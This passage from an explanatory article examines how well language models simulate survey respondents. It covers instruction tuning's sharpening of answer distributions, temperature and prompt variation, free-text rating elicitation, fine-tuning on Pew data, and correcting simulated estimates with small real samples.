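| Real support in the two groups | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 | Likelier answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 54 points | 97 points | 100 points |
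| 75% and 55% | 20 points | 32 points | 12 points | 0 points |

This would explain some of the disagreement between polling studies. Majorities of the American parties often take opposite sides on a political question, and exaggeration is most common in those cases. Men and women, or people of different incomes, more often lean the same way, and a model that sharpens their answers enough will lose the difference between them.

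In an actual silicon sample, the profiles within a group also differ from each other. Some simulated Republicans are young or secular, and their likeliest answer may differ from that of other Republicans. The simulated percentage is then the share of profiles whose likeliest answer is yes, which can be much higher or lower than the real percentage.

### What instruction tuning adds

Researchers had long suspected that instruction tuning makes answers more uniform. Jang and colleagues tested this on three families of small open models, comparing each tuned model with its untuned version, the *base model*. They gave both versions five distributions to reproduce. With tuning, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen.

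Only the base models needed worked examples in the prompt, which could explain some of the difference. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and gradually added the changes that tuning had made to Qwen's weights. The error rose steadily, from 0.20 with none of the changes to 0.46 with all of them. Extra training on text without instructions, mostly computer code, did not cause a similar rise. The base models already had this weakness to a lesser degree, since all three failed on both of the uneven five-option distributions.

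Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how this kind of training changes a profile's influence. They compared seven small open models before and after training, changing one fact in the profile at a time. After training, the average effect of a fact on the log-odds was 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the model. The sharpening account predicts an increase, but the effects did not all grow by the same factor. In OLMo-3, most became stronger while the effect of gender shrank.

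Some newer models follow stated percentages better. In the 70/30 test, GPT-5.4 gave the 70% answer 77% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave it. But survey prompts don't state the percentages, and GPT-5.4's simulated respondents in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* still varied far less than real people.

### Ways of reading out an answer

Most studies run each profile once or several times and count the answers. Raising the temperature makes the answers more varied by dividing the differences between their log-probabilities, but OpenAI's limit of 2 is too low for the 70/30 test. GPT-4o's log-probabilities for the two answers differed by 14.75 in that test, and a 70/30 split requires a difference of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the temperature would have to be about 17. On a subset of 13 survey questions, a temperature of 1.5 reduced the error only from 0.48 to 0.46.

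Varying the prompt helped more. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the profile between runs. The error on the 100 questions fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was in the right direction on 76% of 25 questions, up from 64%. Random changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The method adds no expense and needs no human data, but a simulated respondent whose opinion depends on the order of the options is still a poor model of a person.

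A researcher can also read the model's probability for each option directly. A single run then gives the same distribution as infinitely many sampled runs, with the same sharpening. The sharpening is easier to undo this way, because the researcher can choose the temperature that best fits some human answers and apply it to every question.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on American survey data. In six of eight comparisons, the trained version of a model reacted more strongly to profiles than the base version but matched people's answers less closely. After they fitted one temperature to each version, the trained versions matched the answers almost as well as the base versions. Most of the extra error from training therefore came from overconfidence, at least in these small models. Fitting the temperature to human answers to 32 questions, broken down by group, worked almost as well as using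 all 84.

But adjusting the temperature can't change which group is more likely to say yes. On a separate set of questions, the models got the direction of real group differences right 57 to 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Two halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated simulation would therefore often show the wrong group as more likely to say yes.

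The third way is to ask the model for the whole distribution of answers, as Jang and colleagues did. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, summarise an earlier benchmark by Meister and colleagues in which this method consistently beat both repeated runs and answer probabilities. It produces no individual respondents, so it can't show whether people who support one policy also support another. It also doesn't guarantee correct gaps between groups. Asking the model for probabilities left the parties too similar in Verasight's most elaborate poll and the groups too far apart in the study by Chen and colleagues.

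### Free text instead of a number

Market researchers usually want a rating, such as how likely someone is to buy a toothpaste on a scale from 1 to 5. Models that have to give a number tend to choose 3. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025) let the model reply in its own words instead. A second program turns the reply into an embedding and compares it with a reference statement for each of the five ratings. The closer the reply is to a rating's statement, the more probability that rating receives.

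The work comes from Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products, and PyMC Labs, a statistics consultancy. Both stand to gain if simulated consumers can replace some real ones. PPC Land's *llms achieve 90 accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* reports that the two companies tested the method on 57 surveys of such products with 9,300 human responses. The simulated ratings reached 90% of the correlation that people achieve when they answer the same questions again. The similarity between the simulated and real distributions of ratings was above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

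Free-text answers mainly improved the shape of the distribution. With written product descriptions, GPT-4o already reached almost 90% of the attainable correlation when it gave a number directly, but its distributions had a similarity of only 0.36 to 0.37. Free text is therefore useful to companies that want plausible histograms.

It is less clear whether the method restores differences between people. Each reply partly matches several reference statements, so each simulated consumer contributes a spread of ratings, and the total would look varied even if they all wrote the same sentence. The main results also compare products, not groups of buyers. According to *LLMs make reliable synthetic consumers*, a summary of the study by the software company RaftLabs, the simulations reproduced patterns by age and income but not by gender or region.

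### One question at a time, or all at once

Researchers usually ask the model each question in a separate prompt, which is slow and expensive. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* compares this approach with a "fast" one, in which GPT-5.4 receives a profile and the whole questionnaire in one prompt and returns all the answers. The researchers simulated each of 2,012 Singaporean survey respondents 30 times with both methods.

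| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the mean (human standard deviations) | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation kept | 24% | 23% |
| Match with links between views on immigration | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Match with links between moral views | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Running time | 335 hours | 50 hours |
| Cost | $604 | $302 |

The fast method was slightly better on most measures and much cheaper, but it did not restore the missing variety. The two methods also differed less than their names suggest. The slow method sent some questions singly and others in small blocks, and all eight immigration questions were in one block, so both methods let the model see its earlier answers on immigration.

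A Korean data set gave the opposite result. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulated how 1,392 people had judged 36 true and false claims about COVID-19 in May 2020. Each person's score measured how well they told true claims from false ones. The simulated and real scores correlated at 0.31 with one claim per prompt, but at only 0.12 with all 36 claims in one prompt. The separate prompts also reproduced the links between these scores and people's traits much better. The two studies used different models and questions, so a researcher can't assume that the single prompt, though cheaper, is safe without trying both methods.

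### Training on survey results

All these methods leave the model's stored numbers unchanged. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, instead trained models on real answers. They collected 3,229 questions from Pew surveys with the distribution of answers in each of 22 American groups, such as Southerners or college graduates. For each question and group, the training reduces

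D = Σ p_H ln(p_H / p_M),

where p_H is the share of real people in the group who chose an option, p_M is the model's probability for it, and the sum covers all the options. D is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Like the first stage of training, this penalises a model for ignoring minority answers, but here every example also states which group gave them.

Suh and colleagues trained four base models and tested them on Pew questions left out of the training. They measured how far the models' answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. This distance was 32 to 46% smaller than with the best other method, and 39 to 42% smaller on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For Llama-2-7B, the training removed on average 47% of the error beyond what a fresh sample of people would have. It removed nearly as much for age groups, which were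 not among the 22 groups used in training.

The trained model also used the label better. Suh and colleagues gave it each of several education levels and compared each set of predictions with the real answers of people at every level. Its predictions were closest to the answers of groups with similar education, as real people's answers are. The untrained model's predictions showed no such pattern. A lower average error alone would not show that a model uses the label better, because a model could reduce its error just by becoming less certain about everyone.

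A later test was less encouraging. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same Pew data and had them simulate two newer Pew questions and a national diet survey. On the Pew questions, the error in the average answer was about the same as with an ordinary demographic profile. On the diet survey, the trained models' estimates of Americans' average energy intake were off by 181%, compared with 88% for the ordinary profile. Training on opinions evidently doesn't help a model predict what people eat, and may make its predictions worse.

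Another option is to train the model on a few people from the target population. Choi and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on 74 of their Korean respondents. The version that wrote out its answers had a correlation of only 0.17 with real people's scores. The other used a separate output to give a probability for each option and reached 0.37. How the model gives its answer seems to matter after training too, although each version was trained only once. The better version reproduced the links between traits and scores well overall (0.85 out of 1) but poorly among conservatives (0.40). If the 74 people were typical, only about 11 of them were conservatives.

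Czolgowski and Iyasele trained their models directly on the groups the models had simulated worst. For the Polish model Bielik, the average error fell by 16.8%, and results improved for all five chosen groups. But after the training, its worst-simulated groups were older Chinese people instead of older Americans. A researcher who checked only the groups used in training would not notice this.

### Whether a profile's effect carries over

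Someone who has measured how a model reacts to a profile would like to use that knowledge again. Zhou and colleagues tested how far this is possible with 57 facts about a person, from age to willingness to take risks. For each question with two options, A and B, they calculated

z = ln(P(A) / P(B))

under two profiles that differed in a single fact. The difference between the two values of z is the effect of that fact.

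The study used 181 questions to estimate how instruction tuning changes each fact's effect, then predicted the effects on 45 new questions. The simplest method applied one multiplier to all facts. Using separate multipliers for each fact and type of question improved the predictions only slightly. The improvement was largest in OLMo-3, where the separate multipliers accounted for a further 3.1% of the total squared effect. It was statistically significant in only two of the seven models.

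The multipliers rarely worked for another model. When the researchers reused them and adjusted only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Rewording the prompt also made the multipliers less accurate, and newly measured ones predicted better in all six models tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt did much less harm. A persona checked on one model with one wording therefore needs checking again if either changes.

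Single facts had nearly no effect inside a full profile. In the base models, a fact had only 2 to 10% of the effect it had alone. If a fact alone moves an answer from 50% to 73%, 5% of that effect moves it only to about 51%. Effects this small are sensitive to rounding, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest why adding facts to a long profile so often makes no difference. The models in this study were small and chose between two letters, so larger models answering freely may behave differently.

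### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Another approach accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures by how much. A researcher simulates a large number of people, N, and also puts the question to a small number of real ones, n, whom the model simulates too. If y is a real answer and ŷ a simulated one, the corrected average is

θ̂ = λ × (average of ŷ over the N people) + (average of y − λŷ over the n people).

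The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the simulation affects the estimate. Suppose 85% of 10,000 simulated people support a policy. Of 100 real people, 62% support it, but 83% of their simulated counterparts do. With λ = 1, the estimate is 85 + (62 − 83) = 64%. With λ = 0, it is the 62% from the real people alone.

Krsteski and colleagues tried this with 100 real people on the diet survey and the two Pew questions, about living standards and the Supreme Court. They used a formula to choose the λ that made the estimate most precise. The table shows the error in the average answer as a percentage of the true value, averaged over the three questions.

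| | Simulation alone | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic profile | 55.6% | 4.3% |
| Profile with the person's past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% |
| Training on other Pew surveys | 86.2% | 3.5% |
| Training on earlier rounds of the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% |

The improvement is large, but most of it came from the 100 real people's answers. The average λ was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the simulated answers had little weight in the formula. Adding them made the estimate as precise as one from 101 to 107 real people on average, and 114 in the best case. With λ fixed at 1, the estimate was less precise than one from the 100 real people alone.

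The gain is small because simulations predict individuals poorly. If N is very large and r is the correlation between real and simulated answers, the best choice of λ makes n people worth n/(1 − r²). In the best case, a correlation of 0.35 makes 100 people worth 114. Doubling the value of the sample would take a correlation of 0.71. Gligorić's slides on this work, *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, illustrate the problem with older women of similar weight and the same ethnicity, none on a special diet. Their intake ranged from around 500 to 2,500 kilocalories a day, and the profile gives a model no way to tell them apart.

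A correction can also make a good simulation worse. In the study by Choi and colleagues, people rated the accuracy of the false claims 2.04 on average. One simulation gave an average of 2.02, and correcting it with the 74-person sample moved it to 2.11, because the sample was slightly off.

Training and correction must use different people. A trained model may reproduce the answers it was trained on almost perfectly, which leaves no error for the correction to remove. One of Choi and colleagues' trained models put the same average at 1.57, and the correction only raised it to 1.58. When Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 real people between training and correction, they got the smallest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

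Applying the same correction to everyone doesn't fix the differences between groups. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the answers in the diet survey by the same amount, the error fell in six of seven groups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Adding the same number to men's and women's answers also leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Correcting that gap requires real answers to the same question from both groups. The other repairs need less human data. Rewording and asking for a distribution need none, setting a temperature needs answers to some other questions, and training can use surveys of other groups. But none of them shows how far off the simulation is for a particular group. If simulated answers had a correlation of 0.35 with real ones, adding any number of them to a sample of 100 real people per group would, at best, reduce the standard error of the gap from about 7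 points to 6.6.
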